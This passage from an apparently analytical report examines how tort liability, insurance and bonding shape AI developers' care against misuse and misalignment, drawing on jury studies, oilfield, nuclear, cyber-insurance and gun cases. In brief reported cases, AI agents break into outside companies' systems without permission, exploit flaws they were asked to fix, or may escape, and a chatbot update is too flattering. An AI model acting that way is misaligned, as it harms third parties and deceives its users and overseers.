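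Jurors who moved a party's share of fault across a threshold did not mention the money. One raised the developer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the developer had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though this was not in the story. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. Their evidence is strongest for that rule, which had an estimated effect of only 0.6 points. The 51% rule had an estimated effect of 6.8 points, and its true effect could be as large as 15 points.

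The experiment may also understate the temptation. Participants could see their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to be consistent, and they were not told who could afford to pay. A real juror would know that OpenAI has more money than almost any of its users. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where this would bar the victim from recovering anything. That study could not establish cause, but it examined verdicts from real juries.

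### A real verdict against Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida divided fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver of a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to CBT News, George McGee was driving at about 62 miles per hour and had bent down to look for his phone when the car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement by the Washington Legal Foundation, which sides with Tesla, gives the driver's share as 67%.

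The jury was harder on this user than Carro and Lagnado's volunteers were on the man who went shopping. This fits the finding in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. People may expect more of a user whose job is to watch the machine. If so, a developer that tells customers to supervise its agent at all times could shift some of the blame to them, even if constant supervision is unrealistic.

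In medicine, following an AI's advice may protect the user from liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

Most of what Tesla owed was punitive damages, which did not depend on its share of the fault. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages on top of Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal was pending in July. A developer facing a similar jury would gain more by avoiding a finding of reckless conduct than by moving a few percentage points of fault to the user.

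### Applying the results to misuse and misalignment

In the misuse story, the volunteers gave the developer 78 for blame, not far below the 88 they gave the malicious user. A jury might therefore not treat the user's crime as a superseding cause if the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests.

If a jury divided fault between the developer and the user in proportion to these ratings, the developer's share would still be only about 47%, compared with about 69% in the story with an innocent user. If $100,000 were stolen and the user could not pay, a developer liable only for its own share would owe $47,000 for misuse and $69,000 for misalignment. Under joint and several liability, it would owe $100,000 in both cases. Juries may not assign fault as these ratings do, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that proportionate liability gives developers a weaker reason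 to prevent misuse than to prevent misalignment.

Nguyen and colleagues' proposal would not close this gap, because it covers only unintentional harm. The American Law Institute's Restatement addresses it by making a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional wrongdoing liable for the wrongdoer's share as well. This rule would arguably cover a developer that left out a filter against bank hacking, but not every state follows it.

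In misalignment cases, jurors' willingness to blame the AI may help the developer. California's AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but jurors can still believe it did, and may then assign part of the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests instead that jurors may see an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Carro and Lagnado's results support this only where the developer had neglected testing.

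Real trials would differ from these experiments in ways that could help either side. The stories took a minute or two to read and stated as fact things that lawyers would spend weeks disputing, such as whether better tests would have revealed the danger. Participants also didn't deliberate, which can change jurors' minds. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey gave up, so those who finished were probably better than average at following instructions.

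The largest loss in any of these stories was millions of dollars, and nobody died. The results are therefore weak evidence of how jurors would respond to a catastrophe, or to a small harm that could have become one, which jurors would have to assess under some reform proposals.

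## Evidence from other industries in which firms could not pay for the harm

Victims collect only what the defendant can pay, however a jury divides the blame. Shavell's model predicts that a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause will take too little care. Two studies have looked for this effect in American companies, one in hazardous workplaces and one in the Texas oilfields. The histories of nuclear power, cyber insurance and guns show what happened when Congress or insurers changed who pays.

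The two studies and the nuclear case mostly concern accidents in a firm's own operations, so they are more relevant to misalignment than to misuse. Cyberattacks and shootings are more relevant to misuse because they involve criminals.

### Hazardous work that moved to small firms

Some workplace hazards, such as asbestos dust, take decades to make people ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this delay helps a large company avoid liability. It can outsource the dangerous part of its production to a small, separate company. When workers fall ill twenty years later, the small company may have few assets or may no longer exist.

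Courts made such claims easier to win in the early 1970s. In 1973, for example, a federal appeals court upheld damages against asbestos makers that had not warned the workers who handled their products. Ringleb and Wiggins expected this change to affect how many small companies started up in risky sectors. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the new liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered those sectors.

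This evidence is indirect, because a count of new companies does not measure how much care small firms took or how many workers fell ill. Large companies also had other reasons to buy from small ones, such as cheaper labour, and federal workplace safety regulation began in the same period. Trout cites this study and the Texas one together as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, but this study seems weaker than that.

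An AI developer could try something similar by licensing its model to a thinly funded start-up that runs it as an agent. This would protect the developer less than it protected the manufacturers, because the developer trained the model and could still be liable for training it carelessly. The developer might be better protected if a subsidiary with few assets trained the model, since a parent company is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts.

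### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

The evidence from Texas is much better. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak methane and pollute groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and stays open unless the state plugs it. In the online appendix to his study, Boomhower estimated that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but he warned that this estimate depends on many strong assumptions.

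In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every well operator to post a bond or an equivalent. Typically, the operator pays a yearly premium to a company that promises to pay the state if the operator fails to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), these companies based premiums on an operator's ability to cover its environmental costs and its safety record. An operator with little money and a bad record could no longer rely on bankruptcy to keep the cost of its dangerous wells low.

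*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares operators that had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. Both groups existed for a year from March 2002 because each operator had to comply with the rule only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that Texas had assigned. The paper also compares small operators with large ones, which could already pay for their own clean-up, and Texas with Louisiana.

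| Outcome | Before bonding | Once bonding began |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of operators: share leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of operators: share leaving the industry in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing operators | about 0.08 | about 0.025 |
| New orphan wells per month | about 16 | about 3 |

Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators when they became bonded. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% across the state, with no meaningful change among large operators. Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison to account for wider trends.

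The contrast between small and large operators is the most persuasive evidence, because the same law applied to both and mainly affected those that could not have paid. It also fits Shavell's prediction that such firms do too much of a risky activity and take too little care. But the results don't cleanly separate these two problems. Some of the improvement came from operators with the worst records leaving the industry and larger firms taking over their production, rather than from operators taking more care.

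Boomhower's evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than his evidence on output. For those two outcomes, he compared Texas before and after June 2001. Another change at that time could have caused the drop, although he found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain it. About half of the blowout records lacked a drilling permit number, so he could not reliably tell whether the drop in blowouts came from small operators. Arranging a bond also costs money, so some operators may have left because they were short of cash rather than because they had been relying on bankruptcy.

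The bonds also cover only a small part of the harm. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 wells must post $250,000, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. If that operator abandoned all its wells, the bond would pay for at most an eighth of the work. Bonding clearly changed what small operators did in its first years, but it did not solve the problem. Inside Climate News reported a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in April 2026, and *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) put the bill at $202 million.

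One reason may be that operators can sell their old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year 8% of the wells changed operators, and the less a well earned, the more likely it was to go to a small firm. According to the NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than unsold wells.

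This looks like the manoeuvre that Ringleb and Wiggins described, and here the researchers could observe what happened to the hazard afterwards. Some of the sales may have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer. But low costs are a weaker explanation for why wells stay unplugged after they stop producing.

#### Which AI companies resemble small drillers

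The operators that changed their behaviour were tiny. The smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year, and even the largest fifth included operators that earned only about $1 million. For most harms, OpenAI and Google resemble the large operators, which barely responded to the law. Making them prove that they could pay for a $2 billion cybercrime would probably achieve little, because they already can. The same requirement might change the behaviour of a start-up that builds agents on another company's model.

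Even Google could not pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it would be in the same position as a small driller that cannot pay for the harm it causes. The Texas results suggest that Google would then take too little care, but they don't show how large the shortfall would be. A surety company can price a bond on a well because it knows roughly what plugging costs and how often operators fail, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI model that might escape.

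Size may also protect an AI developer less than it protects a driller. Boomhower's theory assumes that accidents at different wells are independent, so a firm with hundreds of wells can pay for an accident at one from its profits on the others. But copies of an AI model share flaws, so a developer could face many claims at once, just as it was losing customers.

### Compulsory cover and a cap for nuclear power

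Nuclear power is the industry in which Congress has dealt most directly with harm that no single company could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to arrange compensation in advance and, in return, limits what the industry has to pay.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. The two layers total about $16.3 billion per accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

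Victims also have an easier time in court, because the owner must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the scheme also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. A similar scheme for AI could therefore pay victims of both misuse and misalignment without anyone first having to decide which had occurred.

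Critics call the cap a subsidy because it relieves the industry of part of the cost of its worst possible accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can rely on getting paid, and faster than through ordinary lawsuits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million.

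The size of the subsidy depends on the comparison. The cap saves the industry a lot of money compared with paying for all the harm. But without the Act, a company that owned little besides one reactor would go bankrupt long before it had paid $16.3 billion, so victims might get less. The cap more clearly subsidizes an owner that could pay more than $16.3 billion by itself.

Trout thought the largest AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill. If Congress copied the nuclear cap at its present level, it would excuse them from damages they could afford. Congress would have to set the limit far higher to avoid this.

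#### What the pool does for safety

The shared layer gives an owner little reason to make its own reactor safer. If a reactor caused $10 billion of damage, its owner would pay the same share of the excess as owners whose reactors had no part in the accident, and could spread the payments over several years. The arrangement does encourage owners to watch one another, because each helps pay for the others' accidents. An owner could also lose its reactor in an accident, whereas a developer whose model did harm on somebody else's computers would still have the model unless a court or regulator took it off the market.

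Government cover has not always rewarded care either. Trout notes that the fees nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more impressed by the private insurers. He writes that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, when the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, despite having very little data. He also gives them some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. It is hard to know how much they deserve, because federal regulators license and inspect the same plants.

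The pooled layer has never been used, because no accident has caused more damage than the first layer could cover. An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers each promised $50 billion, the pool would total $250 billion, or 2.5% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the catastrophe might ruin all five at once. Nuclear accidents also leave courts, governments and most of the economy intact. None of the industries discussed here, including nuclear power, has experience of compensating for a disaster that threatened everyone.

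### Insurers who did little for computer security

Supporters of compulsory insurance often hope that insurers will also make their customers safer, since an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. People who received these notices could sue, and companies bought insurance against the suits. By 2015, a breached company's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, according to one study.

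In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to offer discounts to customers who took them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the market grew but did little to strengthen security.

Insurers' main difficulty was measuring the risk. Few companies had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. They also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones because they relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which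 requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurance priced this way can make a company less careful than liability alone would. Suppose a $50,000 security upgrade would save a company $100,000 in expected losses from attacks. An uninsured company would buy it, but a fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its security would have no financial reason to, because the insurer would get the savings.

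Insurers found ways to reduce their losses, but not always by preventing attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. Omitting this information protects the company in court but makes it and its insurer less able to learn from the attack.

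Trout sees this record as less bleak. He says cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium grows with the size of the business, so it discourages companies from expanding a risky activity too fast. He also argues that insurers priced big attacks well, since American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums in 2017, despite two notorious worldwide attacks that year.

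The last point shows that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, which they could do without making anybody safer. The new scanning is more relevant, but its effect on the number of successful attacks is unclear. A comparison of similar companies with and without insurance, like Boomhower's of drillers with and without bonds, could show whether insurance makes companies safer, but neither side offers one.

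#### Attackers, accidents and a handful of developers

Schwarcz and Wolff's account applies best to misuse, because people who misuse AI models also adapt to safeguards, and their victims may not know that a model was involved. Harm from misalignment, by contrast, may involve no human attacker. Trout points out that testers can try to provoke bad behaviour in a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents could in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they expect the technology to change too quickly for old data to help much.

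The comparison also fits companies that use AI better than those that develop it. Cyber insurers mostly cover companies that run software, and they have thousands of customers, whom they cannot afford to examine individually. An insurer with five AI developers as customers, and billions of dollars at risk on each, could afford to send in a team of engineers. But it would have trouble spreading its risk, because many businesses depend on the same few models, and one flaw could lead to claims from many of them at once.

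### Gun makers and the 2005 statute

Congress, not the size of the companies, limited liability for guns. Starting in 1998, more than thirty American cities and counties sued gun makers, alleging that the makers supplied careless dealers or created a public nuisance. Most of these suits failed. In 1999 a Brooklyn jury found several makers negligent in marketing and distributing handguns, but New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that they had not owed the victims a duty of care in doing so.

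The threat of liability still changed one company's plans. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to put locks on its guns and hold its dealers to stricter rules, in return for relief from some of the suits. Its main competitors did not follow, and gun owners boycotted the company, an example of honest customers punishing a company for precautions against misuse.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm from criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. The act also required courts to dismiss such suits already under way.

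The Act still lets a victim sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. A victim can also sue a maker or seller who knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a legal cause of the harm. Victims can sue over defective guns too, unless someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, which the Act treats as the only legal cause of the injury. This rule settles the superseding-cause argument in advance, whereas AI developers would have to win it case by case.

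Plaintiffs have had some success with the exception for firms that break the law. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington over the marketing of the rifle used in the shooting, which its subsidiary Bushmaster had made. Connecticut's Supreme Court let that claim go ahead in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington was bankrupt by then, so its insurers paid. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico because it had not plausibly alleged that gun makers helped dealers break the law.

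The history does not show whether gun makers became less careful after 2005. The Act took effect nationwide at once, leaving no state without it for comparison, and it removed little liability because plaintiffs had rarely won before. Makers have been slow to sell guns that only their owner can fire, but the boycott of Smith & Wesson suggests that customers may be as much the reason as the Act.

#### A similar shield for AI

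This history concerns only misuse. If Congress passed the same rules for AI, they would protect a developer from most suits when a user orders an agent to rob a bank, but not when the agent robs one without being told to, because nobody would have committed a deliberate crime. The Act is also more generous than Ball's safe harbour, since gun makers do not have to pass an audit to keep their protection.

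The case for such a shield is weaker for AI. A gun maker usually has no control over a gun by the time someone fires it, whereas a developer can still control a model that it runs itself. The exception for sellers who should have known not to supply a particular customer might therefore matter much more. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for instance, could argue that OpenAI went on supplying ChatGPT to someone it had banned, though OpenAI could answer that it did not know about her second account.

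The 2005 Act ended suits already under way, which also shows that liability can disappear after the harm has happened. A developer that thought Congress might do the same for AI would have less reason to prevent misuse, even if it could pay all the damages.

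## How insurers and AI developers have responded to liability

Courts have decided very little about AI liability so far, but insurers have changed what they sell. Insurers' choices affect how much victims can collect and, in theory, how careful their customers are.

### What insurers now exclude

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage they cause to third parties. Few of these policies used to mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers covered AI risks implicitly, for example by treating a model's failure as a software error under a technology company's policy.

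In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as libel. Another removes cover only for injuries such as libel, and the third applies to policies on products and completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO's definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. It therefore applies to chatbots and almost any agent built on a language model.

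The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. It applies to any actual or alleged use or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, the exclusion would let Berkley refuse a claim even if the only person who used AI had no connection to the policyholder.

It is unclear how many insurers have adopted such wording. A co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. In July 2026 one of the people who wrote them still did not know how many had, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but some might hold back for fear of losing customers. In September most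 insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, said that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*).

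We can infer little from the exclusions about how insurers rate the danger of misuse or misalignment. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that the number of AI lawsuits more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the categories listed are patents, copyright and violations of privacy, each with 10% to 12% of the cases. An insurer worried only about copyright would have good reason to add an exclusion.

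Exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, and they could improve or reduce safety. Suppose a clinic with $1 million in assets uses an AI agent that causes $5 million of injuries. If the clinic has a $5 million policy, its patients can collect everything. If the policy excludes AI, they can collect at most $1 million from the clinic, and have more reason to sue the developer. The clinic may be more careful without coverage, but it can lose only $1 million, a fifth of the harm. It might also stop using the agent. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats slower adoption as a drawback, though in Shavell's terms it is a benefit wherever the agent does more harm than good.

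### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against risks such as a model performing worse than promised, making things up or infringing copyright, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Testudo's policy also covers bodily injury and property damage from relying on a model's output.

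Testudo designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' models. At launch it would not insure developers, or companies that customise a model to build their own product, because, it said, developers already had cover under technology policies. That reason is weaker now that insurers are adding exclusions to professional policies too. Testudo also promised customers that it would not require time-consuming audits. This probably helps it win customers, but an insurer that does not inspect its customers' precautions can do little to improve them. Cyber insurers that relied on questionnaires had the same problem.

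### Whether any policy separates misuse from misalignment

No policy described in public reports distinguishes harm a user ordered from harm a model caused on its own. The ISO and Berkley exclusions apply to both. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, an insurer using the broadest ISO exclusion could refuse the claim whether or not a criminal had told the agent to do it.

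Cyber insurance pays a company for its own losses after an attack, and most policies assume a specific security event, such as a break-in. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies, insurers began asking whether an autonomous AI fits their definition of an attacker, Claims Journal reported in August 2026. The head of Armilla said that cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents, but that the harder cases had no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised access.

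Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent instead exploits one of the flaws and exposes private data. The company may have trouble claiming on its cyber insurance because it gave the agent access. Hugging Face would have had an easier claim in July, since OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter its systems. Both cases are examples of misalignment, so whether anyone authorised the access matters more to a cyber insurer than the model's goals or its user's intentions.

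As of August, most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI. QBE, for instance, said it would keep covering conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. But executives told Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing two exclusions. One would exclude losses from a failure in a single model that hurts many companies at once. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. Under the second exclusion, a customer whose agent bought an unwanted conference sponsorship would probably have to pay for it.

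### How OpenAI and Anthropic pay for lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that get the most attention, have bought much less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Its cover was at most about 0.5% of that total. No newer figure for OpenAI's cover is public.

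More is known about Anthropic because it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In the filing, the company warns that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. This is close to Weil's definition of an uninsurable risk, except that Weil is referring to harm too large for any court award to cover, not just too large for insurers.

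Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic paid part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not cover all of it. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has made uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses without an upper limit. In Tsoy's model, developers and their customers can move liability between them by contract, and these indemnities show that they do so in practice. However, indemnities in this industry often concern copyright rather than physical harm or hacking.

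According to EconoFact, AI companies self-insure because they faced lawsuits before they had profits to pay for them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is no longer true of Anthropic. He calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could pay the $20 billion bill that Trout used as a test. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster drove away its customers, the victims might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the money.

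A shortage of insurance does not necessarily weaken deterrence, because a developer that pays for harm out of its own money has more reason to prevent it than one whose insurer pays. But when a developer sets money aside instead of buying insurance, no insurer inspects its precautions or pays victims if it goes bankrupt.

### Safety changes and the suits before them

Negligence law is likely to encourage filters and monitoring more than alignment research, because courts can check filters and monitoring more easily. If developers respond to this incentive, they are likely to add visible safeguards soon after lawsuits and to change their alignment research less.

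| Safety change | When | Related lawsuit | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents had sued a month earlier | Press coverage and a federal inquiry into chatbots |
| Character.AI bans under-18s from open-ended chats | November 2025 | Garcia and other families had sued | Questions from regulators and proposed laws |
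| OpenAI refers more accounts to the police | February 2026 | None yet over Tumbler Ridge | Demands from Canadian ministers |
| OpenAI lets four outside evaluators monitor tests before release | November 2026 | California sued the same day | The state's investigation and criticism of earlier break-ins |

The controls for teenagers fit the theory best. The Raines sued on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI promised parental controls a week later and released them by the end of September. OpenAI may have been working on them already, but the suit seems to have affected at least the timing of the announcement. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure was legal, because the complaint was also front-page news. When Character.AI announced its ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

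OpenAI changed its rules on calling the police before anyone was known to have sued it over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In late February 2026, after the press revealed that its staff had considered reporting the shooter, Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain. It told them it had loosened its criteria and would now refer an account like hers to the police. The first suit followed in March. OpenAI's lawyers must have expected one, so liability may still have played a part in the change.

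The evaluators are a better test of whether liability encourages precautions against misalignment. They are supposed to find failures that OpenAI has not anticipated, including agents that escape. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced them on 16 November, the day California sued. OpenAI could hardly have arranged this in a day, but the state had already subpoenaed it in late September. Anthropic also agreed to accept evaluators inside the company, according to Mowshowitz, although no state was known to have sued it over its agents. Because the two competitors took the same step within weeks of each other, a shared pressure seems a better explanation than a suit against only one of them.

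In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, within days of releasing it and without any known lawsuit over the flattery. Users had complained about the update and mocked it online. This is what one would expect from Trout's distinction between harm to customers and harm to strangers, since the people a flattering chatbot annoys are the developer's own customers.

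The changes in the table address both misuse and misalignment. All of them are precautions that an outsider can see, and none is research into why models misbehave. This gives some support to the idea that liability favours precautions a court can check. It gives weaker support to the idea that liability favours misuse safeguards, because the lawsuits and precautions began to concern misalignment too once agents started breaking into other companies' systems. Four changes are too few to settle much, and the table may miss research, which gets less press coverage than a new setting for parents.

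### What developers spend on each kind of safety work

The claim that liability motivates more spending on misuse safeguards than on alignment is based on theory and the timing of a few events. Spending figures would be much better evidence, but no major developer is known to publish separate figures for the two, or how many people it employs on each.

Even with such figures, separating work on misuse from work on misalignment would be difficult. Training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking prevents misuse, but it uses many of the same methods as training a model to follow its developer's intentions. A system that monitors an agent's written reasoning can detect both a user's instructions to steal and the agent's own plan to do so.

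In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known public commitment of resources to alignment research, promising a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. No lawsuit prompted the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned, and one of them said the team had struggled to get computing power. The episode suggests that a developer may promise a lot of alignment research without legal pressure, and that tort law does not stop it from abandoning the promise.

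Testing the claim properly would require several years of data on spending by type of work, from developers that had faced suits and similar ones that had not. Boomhower could compare Texas drillers this way because the state kept records on every well.

### Moonshot and other reasons to be careful

Developers sometimes add safeguards even where a lawsuit seems unlikely. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. No publicly known lawsuit or threat of one explains the decision, and victims of a hacker abroad would have had trouble suing Moonshot and collecting damages. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so it could not have relied on monitoring to limit misuse.

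Moonshot's example shows that a developer with little fear of damages will sometimes pay for a misuse safeguard, but not that it will pay for adequate ones. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored only 33%. Stronger liability might have led Moonshot to remove more material or keep the weights private. The decision could also matter in lawsuits against other companies. Plaintiffs have had few safer designs to point to, but can now cite a competitive open-weight model whose developer filtered its training data.

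AI developers may do safety work to keep customers rather than to avoid liability, but concern about losing customers can also discourage that work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that a severe incident could damage customers' trust, and that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

Governments can act faster than courts. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against an export control. Fortune (2026) reported that by then the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use of Claude. A developer that can lose a major customer this way may worry more about officials than about a jury several years from now. But officials do not always want more caution, and the dispute was partly about limits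 Anthropic had placed on how the military could use Claude.

Employees also put pressure on developers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Staff who worry about catastrophe push their employer to guard against harms that no court could make it pay for, and they understand alignment research better than a jury would. This may be one reason developers do alignment research at all.

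As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so someone who owns no stock could not use it to sue if a Claude agent emptied their bank account.

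Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Four nonprofits had sued the company earlier that month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the suit prompted these decisions. The suit looked weak, and Anthropic also had staff, regulators and future shareholders to consider. The changes in the table may likewise have had causes other than liability.

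### Whether liability makes developers test and disclose less

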